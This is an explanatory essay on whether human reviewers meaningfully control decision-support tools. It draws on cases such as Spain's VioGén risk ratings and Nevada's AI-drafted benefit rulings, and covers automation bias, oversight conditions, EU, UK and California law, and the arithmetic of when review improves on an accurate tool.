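# Human control over decision-support AI: keeping review meaningful when recommendations are precise but imperfect

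## Decision-support tools and the control problem

Decision-support tools are programs that give a prediction, score or recommendation to a person with the formal authority to decide. This person, the reviewer, may accept, change or reject the advice, and a decision that departs from it is called an override. Courts in the United States consult these tools on prison sentences, child-welfare offices use them to identify children at risk of abuse, and police in most of Spain use one called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack the same woman again.

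On 11 January 2022, a police officer near Madrid went through VioGén's 35 yes-or-no questions for Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The questions included whether he had used a weapon and whether there were money problems. The program rated her "low risk". Spanish officers learn in training that they may overrule the rating when the evidence calls for it. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, reports that the police accepted the rating and Hemid went home without further protection, seven weeks before her husband killed her.

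Officers had some reason to trust a reassuring rating from VioGén. About 14% of the women it rates at low risk later report further harm, as do about 8% of those it rates at negligible risk. Spain's interior ministry, which runs the system, says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007, but it has refused outside audits, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to the software. Over the same period, 247 women were killed by a current or former partner after an assessment, about 0.03% of all reported victims. The Times looked at 98 such killings that a judicial body had reviewed and found that 55 of the women had a negligible or low rating. The ministry replies that some killings came more than a year after the first assessment, or that a different partner was responsible. The officer in January 2022 could not have used any of these figures to tell whether this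 particular woman would be harmed again.

### Advice and decision

*AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) distinguishes full automation, where the software's output triggers the measure directly, from decision support, where nothing happens until a person decides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for the possible arrangements: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. Decision support nominally puts the reviewer in the loop.

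Recommendations are often tied to specific actions. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* explains that a VioGén rating of "medium" means an officer follows up within 30 days, and "high" means within a week. Lina died three weeks after a "medium" rating. An officer who disagrees with a rating has to take a further step and be ready to justify it, while one who agrees need do nothing more. Sanz Gallardo calls the result a concealed decision.

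The rating can also figure in a judge's decision. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible-risk score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Other judges rely on the rating less. Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women whom the tool rates low risk and sometimes finds no danger to women rated high risk.

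### From formulas to drafted rulings

VioGén began as an actuarial tool. Its designers searched crime statistics, police records and earlier research for factors associated with repeat violence, turned them into a questionnaire, and gave more weight to some answers, such as those reporting signs of jealousy or suicidal tendencies in the man.

In a machine-learned score, a program derives the weights from many past cases. The child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, takes about 15,000 calls a year, and call workers must decide which to investigate. The workers can look up hundreds of items of administrative data on the adults and children concerned, more than they can use systematically in each case. The county therefore introduced a tool that reduces the data to one risk score, as De-Arteaga and colleagues describe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The model estimates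 the probability that an investigation will end with the child's placement outside the home, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Placement is an official act and only a proxy for harm to the child. The worker has also heard the caller, so the worker and the model each draw on information that the other lacks. This is probably the best reason to have a reviewer at all.

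Language models have changed the form of the advice. In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was about to introduce a Google system for appeals over unemployment benefits, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in the same publication, describes the system as now in use. It processes the hearing record and the relevant law, then drafts a ruling with its own analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A referee, the state employee who hears the appeal, must sign off on the ruling. The reviewer now gets an argument with facts and legal citations, where an earlier tool would have supplied a number.

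In tests, the Nevada system sometimes cited the wrong law and missed some documents. The agency says it has fixed these faults. The contract required nine in ten of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. A draft takes five minutes and the review another 10 to 30, whereas a referee working alone needs between 10 minutes and several hours. For the simplest appeals, a careful review would therefore use up all the time saved, and the obvious way to regain that time is to shorten the review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, warns that users can keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement.

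### The steps of a review

A review has eight steps, and VioGén shows what can go wrong. The review starts from a *case*, the facts as somebody recorded them. Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview, and her neighbours told the Times that the police never questioned them. The tool turns the record into a *recommendation*, which can be no better than the answers entered. The officer then sees a *display*, which shows one of a few closed categories but not the weights behind it.

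How much *attention* the officer gives the rating depends on their workload. VioGén had more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), and in some places one officer looks after more than 100 victims. To exercise *judgement*, the officer compares the rating with everything else they know. Sanz Gallardo argues that anchoring, the pull of the first value a person receives on all later estimates, distorts this comparison. If the officer still disagrees with the rating, they can *override* it.

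The *outcome* is what then happens to the woman, and *feedback* is whatever the officer and the tool's designers learn from it. Both are unclear here because a high rating brings protection, which prevents attacks. If a protected woman is unharmed, nobody can tell whether her rating was right or needlessly high. Another assault may reveal that a rating was too low. A single officer sees too few killings to learn much from them, but the ministry can pool data on them. Its 2025 reform, VioGén 2, abolished the lowest risk category and made officers collect more context in interviews. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reported that in December 2026 the ministry was preparing further risk factors after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders.

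### Bainbridge's irony

The idea that a person should supervise a machine and catch its mistakes is older than any of these tools, and so is the main objection to it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest. The operators then mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and people are badly suited to both tasks.

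Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy figures without taking them in. Taking over manual control is also difficult, because skill fades without practice and a breakdown demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of the time were relying on skills they had gained by running their plants by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

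Bainbridge's most serious point is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, working faster and taking more variables into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only assess whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting the computer's.

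Only some of this applies to a police station or a benefits office. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet dial does not apply directly to a referee in Nevada, because each appeal is a separate file that needs a signature and can usually wait an hour. The argument about knowledge does apply wherever an agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff, though it is weaker where the reviewer knows things that the tool does not, as in Allegheny County.

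Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates the irony for current AI agents, saying that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably.

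### The control problem and its four difficulties

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues, 2019) brought this line of research to machine-learned decision tools. It defines the control problem as the tendency of the person in a human–machine loop to become complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident when faced with the output of a reliable autonomous system. The problem arises with tools that are reliable enough for users to stop checking them but still err often enough to cause harm. Users stay alert when a tool errs often, and their inattention does little harm when it almost never errs.

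They separate four difficulties. *Capacity* is the limit on how much a person can process. Nobody who supervises high-frequency trading can follow the trades as they happen. *Attention* is the limit on how long a person can watch for something rare. A driver whose car has steered itself for an hour may be slow to take back the wheel. *Attitude* is the trust that builds up with good experience. An officer who has seen a hundred sound ratings expects the next one to be sound too. *Currency* is the state of the reviewer's own skill. A Spanish officer who joined after 2007 may never have judged the danger to a woman without seeing a score.

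The four problems reinforce one another, since a person who cannot follow how a tool works is more likely to overrate it. Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on attitude, which researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) describe using two terms. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because it has usually been right. Automation bias is following a tool's output, or taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that training can remove this tendency and would rather change how the person and the tool divide the work.

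Writers on advanced AI use "control problem" differently, to mean the problem of keeping an agent far more intelligent than people from acting against their interests. In decision support, the reviewer has the authority to overrule the software, and the question is whether they will notice when they should.

### Precise but imperfect

The tools that raise the control problem are precise but imperfect, meaning their output is definite and usually right but sometimes wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 95% of cases. Over 1,000 cases it makes 50 errors, and nothing distinguishes them from the 950 right recommendations, which use the same categories or the same fluent paragraphs. If the errors fall at random, more than a third of runs of 20 cases contain none (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), so a reviewer can easily get through a day's files without seeing an error.

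It is less clear what counts as an error in a risk score. When 14% of people rated "low" risk suffer further harm, a single attack does not prove the rating wrong. The rating may be accurate for the group and still be a bad basis for sending a particular woman home.

Two rates describe how well a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Neither can be calculated from the acceptance rate alone, which is the figure people usually quote about VioGén. Officials told the Times that police accept its scores about 95% of the time; the BBC traces the figure to a 2014 study. For the tool with 50 errors in 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would override those 50 and accept 95% of the recommendations. A reviewer who overrode 50 recommendations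 at random would also accept 95%, but would on average catch two or three of the errors and reject 47 or 48 correct recommendations. Spain's acceptance rate therefore does not show how many bad ratings the police catch. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has good answers on how officers use the tool, because the studies do not exist.

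## What a reviewer needs in order to have control

Two Spanish police officers each accept a VioGén rating. The first has read the whole file and would have raised the rating if something had looked wrong, while the second has not opened the file. Both leave the same entry in the system, but only the first had any control over the result, because the second would have accepted a bad rating too.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls human oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the decisions, rather than being a formality or a symbolic gesture. This test is demanding because a reviewer can work hard without improving the decisions. To meet it, a reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, time, competence and motivation, and lacking any one of these can leave them without control.

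### Taking the conditions away one at a time

*Power* is the most obvious requirement. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. More time or better information would therefore not have helped its members.

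*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a choice that makes no real difference a pseudo-option. Its examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the reviewer's actions by default. An unattractive option is still a real one. An officer who must write a page of justification for every override can still override, but may not want to.

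A person may also be able to influence one part of a process but have no say over a more important part, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. For example, a call worker in Allegheny County can disregard a child's risk score but has no say in the choice to use placement as a proxy for harm.

A reviewer can lack *information* even when everything else is in place. An experienced, unhurried officer with full authority and every wish to protect Lobna Hemid would still have seen a low rating and answers that supported it if nobody had questioned the neighbours. Sterz and colleagues call the missing condition epistemic access, which they define as sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation. It covers what the tool is doing, what could go wrong, what the reviewer can do about it and what would follow. The reviewer only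 needs to know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.

Reviewers need *time*, which is easy to cut without anyone noticing. A careful review of one of Nevada's drafted rulings takes at least ten minutes. If the agency expected twelve rulings an hour, even a well-trained and conscientious referee with the complete file would have only five minutes for each, enough to see whether the draft reads well but not whether it cites the right law.

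*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) retraces an extreme case from March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. Lack of time was not the only failure, because the employee had been looking down and someone watching the road might have braked. But someone who waited for the warning would have had practically no chance of preventing the crash.

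Sterz and colleagues do not list *competence* as a separate condition. They reason that a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so the other conditions already cover it. Competence is still worth checking separately in an office, because a manager can give a complete file to somebody who cannot interpret it. A newly hired referee with enough time, full authority and all the documents will miss a wrong citation if they do not know unemployment law.

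Chiodo and colleagues observe that a reviewer must be as good at the task as the machine to correct its output, but only has to recognise an error to abort the task. This weakens Bainbridge's objection that people whose judgement was too weak to make a decision cannot check it. For example, a doctor who is worse than the tool at reading scans may still notice that a scan belongs to another patient.

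A reviewer also needs *motivation*, because someone who could catch an error may not care to. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides the tool's output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has power, knowledge and skill, but uses them to do harm. Their more ordinary example is a personnel manager who must hire the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely, but that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad ones.

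Sterz and colleagues add a condition, *self-control*, that does not quite fit any of these five. The reviewer must be able to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles on uneventful days may meet every other condition and still be unable to stop their mind from wandering.

The conditions probably affect one another as well. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings don't measure what participants knew, but they suggest that taking away a reviewer's power may also weaken the reviewer's sense of understanding the case.

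### Responsibility, tracking and tracing

Sterz and colleagues define a person's oversight as effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Many philosophers require the first three for moral responsibility, so the definition shortens to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A reviewer who had no way of knowing about an error was therefore neither effective nor morally responsible for missing it.

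The definition treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, and "effective" as short for effective enough in the circumstances. It does not specify how much is enough. That is the difficult part for an agency, which can establish that its officers have authority and training and still not know whether they catch one in ten bad recommendations or nine in ten.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start instead from the debate over weapons that select their own targets. They adapt a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia does not respond to reasons, and someone who has been brainwashed responds to reasons that are not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to a person, a machine and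 an institution acting together, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method tracks a fact if it would report the fact when it holds and not otherwise. In one example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals. For a risk score, the test is whether a woman in greater danger would have received a higher rating, and whether a change in what the police ought to care about would have changed what they did.

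The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to know what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also realise that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how the condition can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, so nobody meets both requirements.

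The same can happen in a welfare office. The developers of a score may know that it predicts an official act rather than danger, and expect staff to allow for the difference. The caseworker knows they are responsible for the decision, but takes the score as a measure of danger. Training the caseworker would put understanding and responsibility in the same hands, and so would making the developers answerable for how offices use the score.

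Unusually, this account does not require the reasons a system follows to be the operator's. A self-driving car should follow traffic law even if its driver has an eccentric view of the rules. Similarly, a benefits tool could be under meaningful human control even if the officer using it has hardly any, provided it follows the legislators' reasons and someone upstream understands it and answers for it. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty for that reason.

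Tracking and tracing are therefore used to assess the whole arrangement. They are less useful for finding out whether a particular reviewer is effective. Sterz and colleagues' conditions serve that purpose. Both accounts include a duty to check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators must find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this unduly difficult.

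### Oversight, control and the number of questions

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes between control and oversight, which laws and guidelines often use interchangeably. *Control* consists of operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures. *Oversight* takes place afterwards or at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. Some oversight is preventive, such as an alarm for unusual outputs, but someone needs a means of control to act on the alarm.

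In these terms, a Spanish officer who can change a rating before it takes effect has control, while the ministry staff who study dozens of killings and revise the questionnaire carry out oversight. The boundary between the two depends partly on what counts as the system, since an inspector at the end of a production line can be seen as part of the line or as an outside check on it. Manheim and Homewood accept either description so long as the organisation writes down which risk the person is there to address, what has to be true for this to work and how it could fail. They argue that saying there is a human in the loop does not show that anyone is supervising anything. Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS and the EU's AI Act all use "oversight" for work that Manheim and Homewood would mostly call control.

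Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by what input the machine requires from the person. They borrow the idea of an *oracle machine* from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is the person. A question is a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The option of stopping the machine does not count.

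In what Chiodo and colleagues call *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries to the person. It computes a result g(x) whatever the person thinks, and the person can only let it through or halt it. In *endpoint action*, the program makes exactly one real query, at the very end. The output is f(p(x)), where p(x) is the material the program has prepared and f(p(x)) is the person's answer, which is the decision. In *involved interaction*, the program makes several real queries, and later questions can depend on earlier answers. It forms a question q1 from x, receives the answer f(q1), uses x and f(q1) to form q2, and so on.

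Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner to compare ways of involving a person in a decision. The planner can offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or go through the journey with the driver question by question, from the departure time to the number of stops. They prefer the last arrangement for anything that could do harm. Each question reveals something about what the program is doing, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. Answering separate questions is also easier for the person. Twenty yes-or-no questions are manageable, whereas a single menu covering every combination of answers would have 2^20 entries, more than a million.

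The more often a person and a machine exchange answers, the harder it becomes to tell whose contribution led to a bad result, a drawback they call unavoidable. They also concede that many small exchanges may hardly change the output. The preference for involved interaction rests on reasoning, not on an experiment. The classification also ignores who is answering, so f in the formula may stand for a careful expert or for someone who gives the same answer every time.

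### The reviewer who always agrees

A doctor who reviews 200 suggested diagnoses and agrees with all of them may be right, since a reliable tool can go that long without an error. But a doctor who signs without looking would produce the same record, so the record alone doesn't show whether the doctor checked the diagnoses.

The tracking condition distinguishes the two doctors because it concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. Sterz and colleagues' conditions also distinguish them, since only the careful doctor knows anything about the cases. The formal taxonomy cannot distinguish them because both doctors work in the same arrangement. Manheim and Homewood would want evidence that the careful doctor can detect a failure. A run of correct diagnoses provides none, so the hospital would have to see what happens when a diagnosis is wrong.

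A doctor might agree with a tool every time because it has a better record than they do. Ferreira defends this policy in *Inscrutable processes*. A child can avoid burns by understanding that stoves are hot, or by obeying a parent who says not to touch the stove. The obedient child is just as safe without knowing why the advice is good. Ferreira calls this mere conformity and argues that people depend on it constantly, as when they follow medical advice or when one court adopts another's conclusion without going through its reasoning. Conformity is part of a division of labour in deliberation that lets people achieve more than they could alone. Guidance that nobody can scrutinise is therefore not automatically inappropriate, and Ferreira thinks it can be judged only by its results.

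This is a good reason to follow the tool, but it does not make the doctor a check on it. Ferreira assumes that the process works, but a reviewer is needed for the cases where it fails. A doctor who defers would follow a wrong diagnosis as readily as a right one. If the hospital has sound evidence for the tool, patients may be well served, but the hospital should then describe the diagnoses as automated and rely on safeguards other than the doctor's signature.

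Where people rely heavily on a tool, the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that the organisation presume the tool is deciding by itself and build its safeguards accordingly. Its example is HART, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating.

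### The reviewer who never hears back

Suppose a benefits officer can overrule any fraud flag, has time to investigate and wants to be fair. Claimants who lose their benefits rarely appeal, and no one tells the officer what happened to them. After five years, the officer has reviewed hundreds of wrong flags without finding out which ones were wrong.

Under Chiodo and colleagues' scheme, there is no problem, since the officer still gives the final answer in each case. The situation looks worse under Sterz and colleagues' definition, because the officer keeps the authority to overrule the tool but gradually loses epistemic access. Training may have given the officer enough knowledge for the first day, but the officer has no way to learn where the tool is weak or notice that it has become worse.

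In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the officer has control in each case, but the office has no oversight. They consider the ability to detect failures necessary for all oversight, and warn that feedback can itself hide errors. In their example, a predictive policing program sends patrols to one district, the patrols record more crime there, and the records then seem to confirm the program's prediction.

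The agency can fix this by following up a sample of closed cases, reopening some of them and telling its staff what it found. The tracing condition supports this approach because it doesn't require the person who signs to be the one who understands the tool's effects.

### Reasons to keep a person that do not depend on accuracy

Some philosophers think a human decision would matter even if it were no more accurate than the tool's. One reason is accountability. If nobody satisfies the tracing condition, the injured party has no one to turn to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing does more than identify someone to blame, because people who know they will have to answer for a system have a motive to prevent harm. To the extent that this is true, accountability is partly a means to accuracy.

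Criminal sentencing is a purer case. The philosopher of law Joel Feinberg held that a community expresses its condemnation of a crime through punishment, so the length of a sentence conveys how wrong the act was. Suppose one judge weighs every case and another copies the output of software that is exactly as good. Their sentences are equally just, but the second judge has formed no opinion of the offence, so a longer sentence from that judge does not express a more serious view of it. The second judge can explain the choice of software but not why a particular offender received six years.

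People who accept this argument need not insist that a judge do the condemning. Public officials could do it on the community's behalf if they design the software or closely control its design, but a private supplier pursuing its own aims could not. Sceptics reply that the conviction and the punishment already condemn the offender, and that the public hears the same words from both judges. Nobody learns all of a careful judge's reasons either, and judges presumably handle many petty theft cases without indignation.

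The more serious reply is that inaccurate decisions harm people. *Iudicium ex Machinae* (Thomsen, 2020) argues that, other things being equal, courts should use a well-designed algorithm for sentencing, because they have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence. The paper argues that such an algorithm would come closer than judges do, since it is consistent and people are poor at weighing many factors together. The same reasoning applies outside the courtroom. If a tool alone gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and human review lowers that to 930, then having a human decide means 20 more people receive a wrong decision.

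The claim that an algorithm would come closer to justice rests on argument rather than measurement, and Thomsen attaches major conditions to it. Machine learning would be the wrong method, because past sentences have often been too harsh and a program trained on them would repeat the injustice. People would have to write the rules themselves from a theory of just sentencing, and the theories conflict. A judge would still have to determine whether there were mitigating circumstances. Thomsen also fears that governments under pressure to look tough on crime would misuse such a system, and concludes that it may be better not to try.

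The case for having a human decide, even if less accurately, seems strongest in sentencing, where part of the purpose is to explain the decision to the offender. It is weak for a medical diagnosis or a VioGén rating. If the police send a woman home to a violent husband, an officer's deliberation does not help her.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human control usually centres on the professional, when it also matters whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. Even when the reviewer is conscientious, that person still needs reasons for the decision and somewhere to appeal.

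### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

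These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the date has since moved. In a November opinion article, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) says that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027.

Sterz and colleagues find the list in Article 14 uneven. It specifies a stop button but leaves vague what counts as a proper understanding of the system's limits. Automation bias is the only bias it names. It covers the tool's output but omits its input, which may matter more in a case like Hemid's. The list also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers, standards bodies and eventually courts will have to settle what each system needs.

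Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Because of the word "solely", organisations have a motive to add a person to the process so that Article 22 no longer applies. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole with guidelines in 2018. Under these guidelines, a token gesture is not enough. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

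In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's staff had played a meaningful part in deactivating the accounts of several drivers suspected of fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown the staff's part to be much more than symbolic, and noted that the company had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had.

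In case C-634/21, SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to banks, argued that the banks make the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Chiodo and colleagues read this as a case of endpoint action that had reverted to trivial monitoring. But the ruling depends on how much the score influences the result, and a loan officer who studies every file and has good reasons to follow the score may also be drawing strongly on it. A reviewer who always agrees for good reasons might therefore pass the Amsterdam test and still leave the score within Article 22.

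The United Kingdom still has special rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but it has relaxed them. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and any assessment of this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without such involvement, but they must inform the person and allow them to make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act does not specify what makes involvement meaningful, but it allows ministers to do so by regulation.

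California has written the most specific definition of human involvement. Its privacy agency regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside the rules, a business must have a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, have until January 2027 to comply.

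| Rule | Power | Information | Competence | Time | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Disregard, reverse or stop | Capacities, limits and output | Competence and training | Not specified | Awareness of automation bias only |
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Authority to change the decision | All relevant data | Competence to change the decision | Not specified | Not specified |
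| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Left to "meaningful" | Left to "meaningful" | Left to "meaningful" | Left to "meaningful" | Left to "meaningful" |
| California privacy rules | Authority to make or change the decision | Output and other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these texts sets a minimum time for a review. A business in California could presumably argue that its staff "analyse" a score in thirty seconds, and a regulator would have to show that this is impossible. Reviewers' motivation is harder to legislate for, though a regulator could at least ask what happens to employees who override a score.

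### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which call for human discretion or limit fully automated decisions. According to Green, there is little evidence that people can do the checking these policies assign to them, as they tend to follow wrong recommendations and override right ones. Green argued that the policies then give agencies a justification for adopting flawed tools, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the human reviewer. Green would make the institution responsible instead. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the proposal, the institution would need evidence that people can oversee a tool before using it.

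Sterz and colleagues reply that it is too early to give up on human oversight, because hardly anyone has said what would make it effective. Operators sometimes catch a machine's errors, and researchers have learned something about what helps them do so. Clear conditions for effective oversight would also let a court or regulator reject oversight that exists only on paper.

The Amsterdam judgment is probably the best evidence for this reply. Uber pointed to its staff, as Green would have predicted. It lost because the law required more than their presence, and the company could not prove anything beyond that. Without a rule about human involvement, the drivers would have had a weaker case. But they had already lost their accounts, and they had to go through two courts to establish that nobody had properly reviewed the decision.

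Green's objection holds against rules that an organisation can satisfy with a job title and a training certificate, but it is much weaker against a rule that makes the organisation prove, before it uses the tool, that its reviewers notice errors. To prove this, the organisation would have to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, which none of the four sets of rules requires.

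## When human review improves on an accurate tool

A reviewer who catches some of a tool's errors can still make decisions worse overall, because they will also overrule some correct recommendations. As the tool becomes more accurate, there are more correct recommendations to wrongly overrule and fewer errors to catch.

### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision

Suppose a tool answers yes or no and is right in a share *a* of cases. Its reviewer has a catch rate of *h* and a false-override rate of *f*. The final decision is right if the tool was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, which happens in a(1 − f) of all cases. It is also right if the tool was wrong and the reviewer overrode it, which happens in (1 − a)h. Adding the two gives

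joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The tool alone would score *a*. Review adds the errors it corrects, (1 − a)h, and takes away the correct answers it spoils, af. It therefore raises accuracy only if

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one, and it climbs steeply as the tool improves.

| Tool's accuracy | h/f must exceed | Highest f that a reviewer who catches half the errors can afford |
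|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

If a tool gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct recommendations makes the results worse. On average, the reviewer corrects 25 errors and introduces 28.5 new ones, so the number of correct decisions falls from 950 to 946.5. For review to improve on this tool, the share of errors corrected (h) must be more than 19 times the share of correct recommendations wrongly overridden (f), and here it is about 17 times.

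An equivalent condition that is easier to use in an office is that more than half of the overrides must be right. In the example, 25 out of 53.5 are right, or 47%. An agency could estimate this share by following up its overrides, without reopening accepted recommendations. It would then know whether review helps, but not how many errors still get through.

The formula assumes only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one always produces the right one. A Nevada referee who rejects a bad draft can still write a bad ruling. When there are many possible answers, *h* should count only the errors that the reviewer replaces with a correct one.

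### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but few agencies would. Suppose that sending a woman home to a man who attacks her again is ten times as bad as protecting a woman who did not need it. An officer who raises low ratings then does more good than harm if more than one in 11 of those overrides (about 9%) is right, while an officer who lowers high ratings has to be right more than ten times in 11 (about 91%).

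The reviewer who reduced the number of correct decisions from 950 to 946.5 could therefore be very valuable or very harmful. If the 25 errors the reviewer corrected were all missed dangers and the 28.5 errors the reviewer introduced were all needless alarms, the reviewer prevented 250 units of harm and caused 28.5. If the corrected errors were all needless alarms and the introduced errors were all missed dangers, the reviewer prevented 25 units and caused 285.

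Comparing the harm from each kind of error can also show that the tool's threshold is wrong. About 14% of the women whom VioGén rates at low risk report further harm. If leaving a woman unprotected who is then harmed were ten times as bad as protecting one unnecessarily, and if protection always worked, an officer could justify raising every low rating. It would make more sense for the ministry to move the threshold for everyone than to rely on each officer to correct it. The ministry would then have to find staff to protect many more women.

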